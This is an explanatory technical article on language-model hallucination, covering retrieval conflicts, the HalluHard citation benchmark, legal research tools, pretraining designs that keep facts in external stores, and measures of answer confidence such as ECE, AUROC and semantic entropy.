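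Fan and colleagues built such a system to check other models' claims. For each claim, a model writes a query and gets back five candidate sources. It chooses up to two web pages and one PDF to fetch in full, decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and if not, searches again, up to five times. The program then does a single lookup, as in basic RAG, splitting the fetched texts into blocks and using embeddings to select the most relevant 1,500 words or so for a final verdict.

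An older checker, SAFE, always makes five searches and reads only the snippets that a search engine displays. To compare it with the new checker, two postgraduate students judged more than 120 claims by hand. The new checker matched their joint verdict on whether a source supported the claim in 87.9% of cases, and SAFE did so in 81.8%. The difference is about seven claims, so it is only weak evidence that searching repeatedly and reading whole documents help.

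Searching the web also gives up one advantage of a store, because site owners can correct their own pages but nobody maintains the web as a whole. Wu and colleagues note that Google's AI summaries recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found mistaken or satirical pages. An agent can also stop searching too early or not search at all. Some systems search only when the model seems unsure, so they depend on how well the model can estimate its own uncertainty.

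### When the passage and the model's memory disagree

Suppose the store contains the secretary's typo, 12 May, but the model would have correctly answered 12 March without retrieval. If the model follows the store, it will now give the wrong date. Always keeping the model's original answer would prevent this error, but then the store could never correct the model's mistakes. A useful system has to distinguish cases where the store is wrong from cases where the model is wrong.

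Wu and colleagues tested six models with more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. They asked each question first without a passage, then with a passage that contained either the correct answer or an altered one. To alter the answers, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar, fictitious or absurd ones, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface. The table gives the results for cases where only the passage or only the model's memory was correct.

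| Model | False passage, correct memory: follows passage | False passage, correct memory: keeps memory | Correct passage, wrong memory: follows passage | Correct passage, wrong memory: keeps memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
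| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

In the remaining cases the model gave an answer that matched neither. All six models accepted most corrections, but they differed widely in how often they accepted errors. GPT-4o, though among the strongest models of its time, gave up a correct answer for a false passage about twice as often as Claude Opus.

Whether false passages are the main danger, as these figures suggest, depends on how often the store is wrong. Suppose 2% of the passages are false, and a model behaves as GPT-4o did and knows 46.7% of the answers from memory. Over 10,000 questions, it would abandon a correct memory for a false passage about 57 times. It would keep a wrong memory despite a correct passage about 214 times, because it would meet that situation far more often. The two errors become equally common when about 7% of the passages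 are false. Wu and colleagues deliberately included many more errors than a normal store would contain, and they warn that their rates do not describe everyday use.

The further a passage's altered answer was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. Asked where Ivan Rybovalov was born, GPT-4o wrongly answered Kharkiv from memory. It switched to Sevastopol when the passage gave that city, but when the passage gave "Simpsonsopolis", it correctly answered Simferopol. This resistance offers some protection against absurd errors but little against plausible ones such as 12 May.

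In the models whose token probabilities the researchers could read, a model was also less likely to follow the passage when it gave its closed-book answer a higher probability. For every 10 percentage points of added probability, the chance of following the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

Wu and colleagues turned this into a simple rule. They had the model answer with and without the passage and kept whichever answer had the higher average token probability. Answers given with a passage almost always had high probabilities, so the rule worked better when they ranked each kind of answer separately and compared percentiles. On an even mix of the two conflicts, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. The share of all cases in which it followed a false passage fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but the share in which it wrongly relied on its memory rose from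 2.1% to 8.5%.

For the store with 2% false passages, the rule would increase the two kinds of error together from about 270 to about 910 per 10,000 questions at these rates, because it would reject so many correct passages. A designer would need to set the rule according to how reliable the store is, and the model's token probabilities don't contain that information.

GPT-4 also followed the passage less often when the prompt told it to use reasonable judgment, and more often when the prompt demanded strict adherence. The standard prompt tells the model to use the passage and doesn't mention that the passage may be wrong, so a model that repeats a passage's error is sometimes just following instructions. Another approach is to train a model from the start to look facts up, which would leave fewer memorised facts to conflict with the store.

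All six models are now several generations old, so their exact rates are out of date. The conflict doesn't depend on the generation, because a retrieval store can correct a model's errors only if the model sometimes relies on the retrieved text over what it learned in training.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

HalluHard tests newer models on longer answers. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the model's first two answers, another model writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text.

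The checker then selects up to five claims from each answer and tests each one against its citation. It records a reference error if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't match the details in the citation, and a content error if the source doesn't support the claim. Either error counts as a hallucination. For example, one model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the correct paper. This is a content error because the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

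For programming, the checker looks at whole answers instead of single claims. It marks an answer as a hallucination if it installs or imports a package that doesn't exist, or calls a function or uses an argument that doesn't exist. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of the other three fields and all 200 in programming. They tested two models both with and without web search, with these hallucination rates:

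| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped most with research and medicine, where both models did very badly without it. It did not help Opus 4.5 in programming or GPT-5.2 in law. Hallucination rates rose slightly in both cases, but the increases were small enough that they could be due to chance.

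For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report reference errors and content errors separately. With search, Opus 4.5's reference errors fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content errors from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's reference errors fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and its content errors from 73.8% to 51.6%. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Opus 4.5's content errors fell "much less" than its reference errors. This is true proportionally, since content errors fell by 65% and reference errors by 82%, but content errors fell more in percentage points (54 against 32).

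The two rates overlap, because a claim that cites a nonexistent paper usually fails both checks. Subtracting the reference errors from all hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

| Share of claims on research questions | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source doesn't exist or doesn't match its citation | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
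| Source is real but doesn't support the claim | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Source is real and supports the claim | 16.0% | 70.4% | 24.7% | 47.4% |

When GPT-5.2 cited a real source, the source failed to support the claim 49% of the time with search, compared with 66% without it. But search also led the model to cite real sources far more often, so the share of all its claims with a real but unsupportive source hardly changed. Opus 4.5 improved on both measures, and most of its claims with search were properly supported.

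This is probably because confirming that a paper exists takes much less information than describing what it found. A paper's title and authors appear on many web pages, and a list of search results is often enough to get them right. The details of an experiment may appear only in the paper itself, which is often a PDF, and Fan and colleagues report that the models could not open PDFs directly from the links they found. A model that cannot open the paper has the right title and perhaps an abstract, and it can fill in the rest from memory or from what such papers usually contain.

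Claude also cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT, which cited research papers more often. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the gap in content errors. If so, part of Opus 4.5's advantage comes from citing pages that are easier to read. Citing such pages is sensible for a general question but less useful to someone who needs the original research.

Scores on Google's factuality benchmark point to a similar difficulty. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on closed-book questions, 73.2% on questions with web search and 62.1% on grounding, or keeping to a source. GPT-5 scored 55.8%, 77.7% and 69.6% on the same tests, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, 83.8% and 69.0%. All three did worse on grounding than with search. The tests measure different tasks, so the gaps don't show the effect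 of search, but the scores suggest that keeping to a source is a separate skill from finding one.

HalluHard instructs its checker to fail any claim only partly supported by its source and any citation with the wrong year, so a more lenient standard would give lower hallucination rates. But the rates also leave out errors that come from the sources themselves, because the test checks only whether a source supports a claim. The checker disagreed with the two students on about one content verdict in eight, and the students disagreed with each other on about one in thirteen.

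Hallucination rates rose from one turn to the next in law, research and medicine, but fell in programming, probably because the questions became narrower. Across seven model configurations that answered research questions without search, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer came up again later. A model's earlier answers stay in the prompt, so an invented reference can influence the next answer much as a false passage would.

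More reasoning was only a partial remedy. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, then rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. For Opus 4.5, the reasoning setting made almost no difference. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more references, so they made more claims that could be wrong.

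Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions to find out when they decline to answer. Some were about invented artworks and papers, others about real ones that few people have written about. The models tended to abstain on the invented ones and answer wrongly on the obscure ones. A real but obscure subject probably leaves a few traces in the weights, enough to prompt a guess. The organist is such a subject, and a search would help most with people like her.

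The newest models in HalluHard came out in December 2025. Without search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning did better than GPT-5 with reasoning, released four months earlier (53.8% against 64.8%), so later models may well have improved further. But Fan and colleagues tested only one generation of each company's models with search, so their results don't show whether content errors are falling over time in such systems.

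### Legal research products

Companies have sold retrieval as a cure for hallucination, particularly to lawyers. Casetext, a legal technology company, claimed to eliminate hallucinations, Thomson Reuters claimed to avoid them, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. The first preregistered test of such products, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), examined Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but far more often than the companies had advertised.

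This is valuable evidence because the products were on sale and used professional legal databases, so a poor store is an unlikely explanation. However, it covers the products as they were in early 2024, and their makers may have improved them since.

HalluHard later tested different systems on 250 legal questions. Fan and colleagues took 200 of the questions from Magesh and Surani's study and wrote the other 50 from past bar exams. With web search, Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 33.0% of its legal claims and GPT-5.2 in 35.6%. These figures are close to the worst result from 2024, but HalluHard tested general-purpose models that searched the open web, and it counted individual claims under a strict standard, so the similarity doesn't show a lack of progress.

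A tool that links every citation to a real case in its database can prevent reference errors, such as the six nonexistent cases that judges sanctioned lawyers for citing. Its vendor could then truthfully advertise citations free of hallucination even if the tool misstates what the cited cases decided, an error a lawyer can catch only by reading the case.

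## Pretraining models to keep facts outside their weights

A RAG system keeps many facts in both its external store and the model's weights, and correcting the store doesn't change the weights. Some researchers have therefore changed pretraining so that the model never memorizes most facts in its weights.

Removing facts from a model after pretraining is much harder than keeping them out from the start. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on ordinary text, then continued its training on text with names replaced by placeholders. Its accuracy on closed-book questions fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, while a model that saw placeholders from the start scored 2.9%.

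Earlier designs attached a store to a model but left the facts in the weights. The nearest-neighbour language model kNN-LM, from 2020, searches a store for contexts that resemble the current text and looks at which word followed each of them. It then mixes those words into the model's own prediction, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

P(next word) = λ · P_neighbours(next word) + (1 − λ) · P_model(next word)

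RETRO, from 2022, retrieves chunks of text from an external store, and the network processes them through extra attention layers while it predicts. According to *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), RETRO showed that a model with a large store can match one with more weights. But RETRO's design doesn't stop the weights from also learning the facts in the store.

### Teaching a model to look facts up

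Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, describe a design that does try to stop this. They call it a Limited Memory Language Model, or LMLM (earlier versions of the paper said "Large Memory"). It begins with the training text. A program inserts a database lookup before each fact, so that a sentence about Napoleon becomes:

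Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The bracket contains a triplet of an entity, a relation and a value. GPT-4o wrote the first lookups for a small sample of passages. Because it could see each whole passage, it wrote some lookups that nothing earlier in the text would prompt. The researchers used another model to find such lookups and discarded the worst 10%. They then trained an eight-billion-weight Llama model on the rest and had it annotate about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. The triplets from all the brackets make up the database, which has 54.6 million entries.

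A small model could not have memorised all the triplets. *KARLA* (2026), which describes a related system, cites an estimate that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per weight. The largest LMLM has 382 million weights, so it would have 14 bits per triplet if it stored nothing else. Specifying one day in a century takes about 15 bits, not counting the name that goes with it.

Pretraining then works as usual, except that some tokens don't count. The model minimises

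L = −Σ mₜ · log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for the value inside the bracket and for the marker that closes it, and 1 for every other token. The model thus learns when to open a lookup and what to ask for, but gets no reward for predicting the value. The date outside the bracket does count, but by then the model can copy it.

Suppose an ordinary model gives the organist's correct birthday a probability of 1/365. Its loss on that date is ln 365, or about 5.9, and the only way to reduce it is to memorise the date. An LMLM that has just read the date in a bracket can bring the loss close to zero by copying it, and the same skill works for every other fact in the corpus. Zhao and colleagues checked this with facts about invented authors. The loss on the values fell quickly under ordinary training but stayed high when they excluded the values from the training loss.

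To look up a fact while generating text, the trained model writes an entity and a relation. A program then compares the embedding of this query with those of the database entries. If the best match has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, the program inserts that entry's value and the model continues writing. Otherwise, the program inserts "unknown".

Wikipedia has no article on the organist, so someone would have to add a triplet with her name, "Birth Date" and "12 March", which requires no retraining. When asked for her birthday, the model might look up her name with the relation "Birthday", which is close enough to "Birth Date" to match, and copy the date it receives, 12 March. If the secretary had typed 12 May, the model would copy that instead. The models that Wu and colleagues tested sometimes did not follow a false passage, but an LMLM has few memories that could contradict its store.

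If nobody has added the organist to the database, the closest entry might be a namesake's date of birth. If that entry scores above 0.6, the model will give the wrong date, taken from a real database entry. If every entry scores lower, the program returns "unknown", so the system at least has a record that the lookup failed. But Zhao and colleagues did not train the model to handle this reply, so after "She was born on unknown" it could continue with anything, including a guess.

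They also examined 50 lookups from a sentence-completion test by hand. Of these, 64% matched exactly, 10% failed because the database had no entry, and 18% failed because the sentence gave too little context. The rest were ambiguous or had several matches. Forcing the model to choose only among existing entries rules out malformed queries, but it made the model's biographies less accurate.

### What the lookups achieved

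To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same Wikipedia text, one with lookups and one without, and compared them on three tests. FactScore splits short biographies written by a model into single claims and measures the share that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model supplies the last words of a factual sentence. Their version of PopQA covers people and things whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. The two Llama models at the bottom of the table are ordinary models released by Meta.

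| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 382 million weights, ordinary | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| 382 million weights, LMLM | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% | 67.3% | 29.4% |

The LMLM came close to LLaMA2-7B, which has 18 times as many weights, and far surpassed both larger models on obscure subjects. Part of its success on FactScore may come from format, since a model trained only on Wikipedia writes like an encyclopedia. When Zhao and colleagues asked LLaMA2-7B for a biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, it produced text resembling a page of book reviews. But the ordinary 382-million-weight model had the same format advantage and scored only 14.0%.

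A score of 31.9% also means that about two thirds of the LMLM's claims had no support. Its biography of Itakura shows how this happens. The model looked up his date of birth and copied it. Its lookup for the year he joined his club returned the club's name, and the model wrote 2013. Its lookup for the manager under whom he became a regular player returned "Japan national team", and the model wrote "Shinji Ono". It also wrote, without any lookup, that he had played baseball when he was young. The lookups prevented errors only where the model looked up a fact and the value returned fitted the query.

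For the biographies, the researchers also raised the probability that the model would start a lookup, and for T-REx they forced a lookup at the blank. Without these interventions, the model would probably look up fewer facts.

Switching off the database lowered the FactScore to 12.8%, slightly below the ordinary model's, and the T-REx score to 38.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from the database. But the model still completed more than a third of the T-REx sentences correctly, some of them perhaps by guessing from the wording. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some facts remain in the weights.

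They also tried moving out only some of the facts, starting with those that were hardest for an ordinary model to predict. These tended to be details such as the birth date of a little-known politician. The easiest were statements such as "Kagoshima District is in Kagoshima Prefecture." For a model with 176 million weights, moving out the hardest half of the facts raised FactScore from 10.1% with no lookups to 26.1%, which was nearly four fifths of the gain from moving out all of them (30.6%).

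The lookups did not noticeably harm general language skills. On five tests of everyday reasoning, the 382-million-weight LMLM averaged 37.8% and its ordinary counterpart 37.7%. But random guessing would score 30.7%, so models this small have little skill to lose. The LMLM took 1.8 times as much computing time to train and 2.2 times as long to generate each token. Annotating the corpus took more computation than training the ordinary model, though it only has to be done once.

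Zhao and colleagues also compared a 355-million-weight LMLM with a RAG system. The LMLM scored higher on FactScore (23.9% against 20.1%) and PopQA (52.0% against 37.5%), but lower on T-REx (58.7% against 75.8%). The T-REx sentences come word for word from Wikipedia, which the RAG system searched, so it could often find the exact sentence it had to complete. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the RAG system used OpenAI's original GPT-2, which was trained on different text.

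*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same group, makes a closer comparison. Its model stores facts as snippets of text instead of triplets. The paper compares it with an ordinary model that has the same design and training text but uses RAG. One of the four tests, SimpleQA Verified, is a revised version of SimpleQA.

| System (360 million weights) | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
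|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with RAG | 42.5% | 33.9% | 15.3% | 86.4% |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9% | 50.6% | 21.7% | 54.5% |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8% | 51.8% | 27.8% | 86.5% |

Each method did better on two of the four tests, and combining them gave the best results on all four. The RAG system found passages by matching words instead of using embeddings, so a better search might have changed how the two methods compared. Still, the results suggest that a model pretrained to look facts up can also benefit from retrieved passages.

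### Correcting and deleting a fact

If the organist asks for her birthday to be removed, the owner of an LMLM can delete the triplet. Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of deletion with TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. A model learns about all the authors and must then forget 5% of the material. A statistical test compares its behaviour on that material with the behaviour of a model that never saw it. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two. A second score, utility, measures how well the model still answers other questions.

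| Method | p-value (forgetting) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Model that never saw the material | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| LMLM based on Llama 3.2 1B, entries deleted | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| NPO, which retrains the weights to forget | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| LMLM with 382 million weights, entries deleted | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Both LMLMs passed, and deleting the entries did not reduce the models' utility. The smaller one scores low on utility because it was already weaker before the deletion. SimNPO preserved nearly all of its model's utility but did not make the model forget.

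Facts from real data would be harder to delete. The researchers annotated every TOFU fact with GPT-4o, so the database held all the facts that the model needed to forget. If an annotator misses a mention of the organist's birthday, that date counts towards the training loss and may end up in the weights, and deleting the triplet won't remove it from there. The database may also hold the same fact several times. Its 54.6 million triplets use 8.5 million relation names, so the same date could be stored under "Birth Date", "Birthday" and "Date of Birth".

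Editing the database can also correct facts. On a benchmark that changes facts and then asks questions that depend on several of them, the LMLM answered 69.6% correctly after such edits, compared with 61.8% for the best competing method. But the LMLM used the benchmark's own clean set of facts, which Zhao and colleagues describe as an upper-bound setting.

### Facts that do not fit into triplets

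A birthday fits easily into a triplet, but it's harder to store why the organist retired, or that she played at two churches until one of them closed. When an annotator has to force such a sentence into a triplet, the result can be a relation like "Manager Under Whom Became Regular Player", from the Itakura biography. A triplet also has no field for uncertainty. An LMLM's database lists a birthday without the source and probability that Bengio and colleagues would attach to it.

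Feldman and colleagues' text snippets can hold more kinds of facts, and each one has a link to its source document. Their model doesn't write a query. When it reaches a fact, it produces a marker, and the list of numbers inside the network at that point (its hidden state) serves as the query. To make these states useful for searching, the researchers wrote a question for every fact in the training text. Training then pulls the state f at a fact towards the state q of its own question and away from the states qₖ of the other questions in the same batch:

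loss = −log [ exp(f · q / τ) / Σₖ exp(f · qₖ / τ) ]

The constant τ controls how strongly close competitors count, and the full version also applies the same penalty in the other direction. The state just before the organist's birthday should therefore be more similar to the state after a question that names her and asks when she was born than to the state after a question about her parish.

This model outperformed a triplet version that the researchers rebuilt at the same size. It scored 34.2% against 22.9% on FactScore, which measures the share of supported claims in biographies, and 21.2% against 5.6% on SimpleQA Verified. The researchers then trained the model on 90 billion tokens of web text instead of three billion tokens of Wikipedia. Its SimpleQA Verified score rose to 21.7%, about the level of GPT-4o mini and above that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though those models had to answer closed-book.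 Its FactScore was 33.3%, so training on thirty times as much text did not improve it.

The new model gives less indication than the old one that an entry is missing. If no snippet has a similarity of at least 0.7, it generates text from its weights, as an ordinary model would. With its store switched off, it answered 0.5% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly. On such questions, this fallback will almost always produce a hallucination, which the system could avoid by abstaining.

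Most of its errors on PopQA, however, came from retrieving the wrong snippet, and a larger store could make this worse. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), a paper on another model with an explicit memory, warns that more entries compete for each query as a store grows, which raises the chance of accepting a wrong fact. Feldman and colleagues enlarged their store from 240 million to 2.2 billion entries and found that the model predicted simple encyclopedia text only slightly less well. This is encouraging, but the measure averages over all words, so the model could get a fair number of dates wrong with little effect on the result.

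The model itself had only 360 million weights, and Feldman and colleagues call their experiments modest in scale. Chatbots are also trained further after pretraining. This changes their hidden states and therefore their queries, so the stored entries may no longer match. How to adapt the store to these changes is an open problem.

### Stores that people cannot read

Some designs store knowledge in a separate part of the system, but not as text. KBLaM, from 2024, turns each fact in a knowledge base into a pair of vectors, a key and a value, and feeds them into the attention of an already trained model. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of its input. Replacing a pair updates the fact without retraining. However, *KARLA* points out that the model attends to the entire knowledge base for every question, so the computation needed for each answer grows with the number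 of facts.

Other models learn their memory during training. A memory layer is a large table of keys and values inside the network. Each step uses only the few best matches, so the model can hold much more with little extra computation. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) applies this idea to rarely mentioned facts and reports that small models with such memory banks match ordinary ones with twice as many weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published its own lookup memory in 2026. Learned memories like these can improve a model's accuracy, but Feldman and colleagues note that people can't directly inspect or edit them.

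| Design | Can people read it? | Can they correct one fact? | What happens if a fact is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM | Yes, as triplets | Yes, by changing the entry | Returns "unknown" if no entry is close enough |
| Co-LMLM | Yes, as text with its source | Yes, by changing the entry | Continues from the weights |
| KBLaM | Only the original facts, not the vectors | Yes, by replacing the vectors | Attention blends what is there, so the model must learn to notice the gap |
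| Learned memory tables | No | Not directly | Nothing marks the gap |

A learned table has much the same drawback as ordinary weights. It may make the model more likely to give the organist's birthday correctly as 12 March, but if the model gives 4 June, nobody can find the faulty entry.

### Taking names out of the training text

Cohen and colleagues pretrain a model without a built-in store. In their preprint, a program replaces each name in the training text with a placeholder but leaves dates and numbers unchanged, so the model might read "PERSON74 was born on 12 March". A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document but can get a different one in the next. The model can therefore learn how to find a birthday in a passage, but not whose birthday it is. When a user asks a question, the program replaces the names in the question and the retrieved passages, the model answers, and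 the program restores the names in the answer.

The method depends on recognising names, and the program missed 10–13% of mentions. The missed names were more likely to be rare, and Cohen and colleagues expect them to account for little of the total knowledge. The organist's name is the kind of rare name the program could miss. The program also gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders. If the parish page used only the organist's title and surname while the question gave her full name, the model would have no sign that both referred to the same person.

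The researchers tested the effect by training pairs of models that differed only in whether the training text contained names. The largest model had three billion weights but was trained on only 2.5 billion tokens, and the longest training run, of 20 billion tokens, used a model with 1.7 billion weights. Both runs are tiny by current standards. The researchers also fine-tuned each model on every benchmark before testing it, so the results don't show how one general-purpose assistant would behave.

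The table gives results for models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 10 billion tokens. Each model received five Wikipedia passages per question and could abstain. Models give short answers in Natural Questions and TriviaQA, while in FEVER they judge whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

| Test | Ordinary: score | Ordinary: abstained | Knowledgeless: score | Knowledgeless: abstained |
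|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 11% | 44.9 | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 10% | 63.4 | 17% |
| FEVER | 79.6 | 13% | 84.2 | 20% |

The knowledgeless model did better on all three, although it had almost no facts stored in its weights. On LAMA, a test of factual sentences, it scored 2.1% closed-book, against 27.3% for the ordinary model. Other changes to the training text, such as hiding random words or swapping names for other names, raised the Natural Questions score to only 36.9–38.1. The gain therefore seems to come from the placeholders rather than from noisy text in general.

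Cohen and colleagues also report scores for cases where the search missed the right passage. The ordinary model scored 54.3 and the knowledgeless one 62.7, compared with 86.1 and 89.4 when the passage was found. They don't say which test these figures come from, but it is probably FEVER, because both models' overall scores on it lie between their two figures, while the ordinary model's overall scores on the other two tests are lower than either of its figures. On FEVER, "not enough information" can be the correct answer when no passage settles the claim. The result therefore suggests that the knowledgeless model is better at recognising insufficient evidence, but it is little evidence of how the model handles open questions, such as a person's birthday, where it has nothing to answer from if the passage is missing.

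In another experiment, the models could choose whether to search. On Natural Questions, the knowledgeless model searched 56% of the time and the ordinary one 41%. The knowledgeless model also gave unsupported answers less often (13.2% against 21.5%). But 56% is still surprisingly low, because a model with almost no facts in its weights should search nearly every time. Removing facts from a model evidently doesn't train it to recognize that they are missing.

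The knowledgeless model's confidence was more informative, however. Cohen and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of an answer's first token, on questions that came with a passage. For the models trained on 20 billion tokens, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.104 for the ordinary model and 0.076 for the knowledgeless one. Confidence also separated correct answers from wrong ones better in the knowledgeless model. When a correct and a wrong answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher confidence 80.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% in the ordinary model. One possible reason is that a model without memorised answers has fewer familiar but wrong ones to be confident about, but the experiments don't test this.

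The researchers then trained both kinds of model to abstain. They fine-tuned each model on half of the LAMA training questions and tested it on the other half. Wherever it answered wrongly, they changed the target answer to "I don't know the answer", then fine-tuned the model again on this second half. Averaged over five model sizes, the knowledgeless models were correct 73.6% of the time when they answered, compared with 52.7% for the ordinary models. They also answered a slightly larger share of all questions correctly (22.8% against 19.9%), so their higher accuracy did not come merely from refusing more often.

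## Estimating whether an answer is right

Cohen and colleagues checked their models' confidence for both calibration and discrimination. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. Most methods base their estimate on the model's own token probabilities, repeated answers, stated confidence or internal activations. These methods detect many of the errors a model makes when it is guessing, but they do much worse on errors it makes every time.

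### Three measures of confidence

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 with a confidence of 0.5 and gets 50 right. The gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.2 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.1.

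Errors inside a bin can cancel out. A bin that runs from 0.8 to 1.0 might hold 50 answers with confidence 0.8, all of them right, and 50 with confidence 1.0, of which 40 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are then both 0.9 and the gap is zero, although the confidence is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared difference between each confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better:

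Brier = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. It is the probability that a correct answer picked at random has higher confidence than a wrong one picked at random, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_correct > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_correct = c_wrong)

A score of 1 means that confidence separates correct from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Here are all three measures for the model above and two variations, each with 120 correct answers out of 200:

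| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for half of the answers (70% right), 0.5 for the rest (50% right) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| The same answers, with 0.9 changed to 0.7 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The model that always reports 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It still has a better Brier score than the overconfident model, which can tell them apart a little. Once someone has checked enough answers, the overconfidence is easy to correct, because a program can replace every 0.9 with 0.7. No such adjustment helps the model that always reports 0.6, so it makes sense to compare methods by AUROC first and choose a threshold for answering later.

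### Token probabilities

The estimate that needs the least computation uses the token probabilities that the model already produces when it answers. If the model gives "12" a probability of 0.5 and then "March" 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.4. This product becomes tiny for long answers, so researchers often use the geometric mean per token instead, which is 0.63 here.

This method requires no extra computation, but it does require access to the model's probabilities. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) note in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* that most deployed models don't expose them. The method also gives a date too low a score when its probability is split between two wordings.

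Kadavath and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of wording in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the starting point for much of the later work. In their P(True) method, they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. Different wordings of the same date then lead to the same one-word verdict. A related score, P(IK), for "I know", estimates before the model writes anything whether it can answer a question. According to Kumaran and colleagues, this and later work found token probabilities well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Open-ended questions are harder, and P(True) requires a second pass through the model.

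### Agreement between repeated answers

A model that is guessing tends to give different answers to the same question, as the chatbot did with Adam Kalai's birthday. The simplest way to use this is to sample several answers and treat the share that agree with the main one as the model's confidence.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure disagreement between meanings instead of wordings. Their method samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each entails the other, which a smaller language model can check. In the simplest version, the share of samples in group k is p_k, and the semantic entropy is

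H = −Σ_k p_k · log₂ p_k

The table shows this for ten samples in three invented cases:

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Mozart: "27 January" five times, "January 27" five times | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |
| Organist, half-remembered: "12 March" four times, "March 12" three times, "4 June" twice, "21 March" once | 1.85 bits | 1.16 bits |
| Organist, unknown: ten different dates | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |

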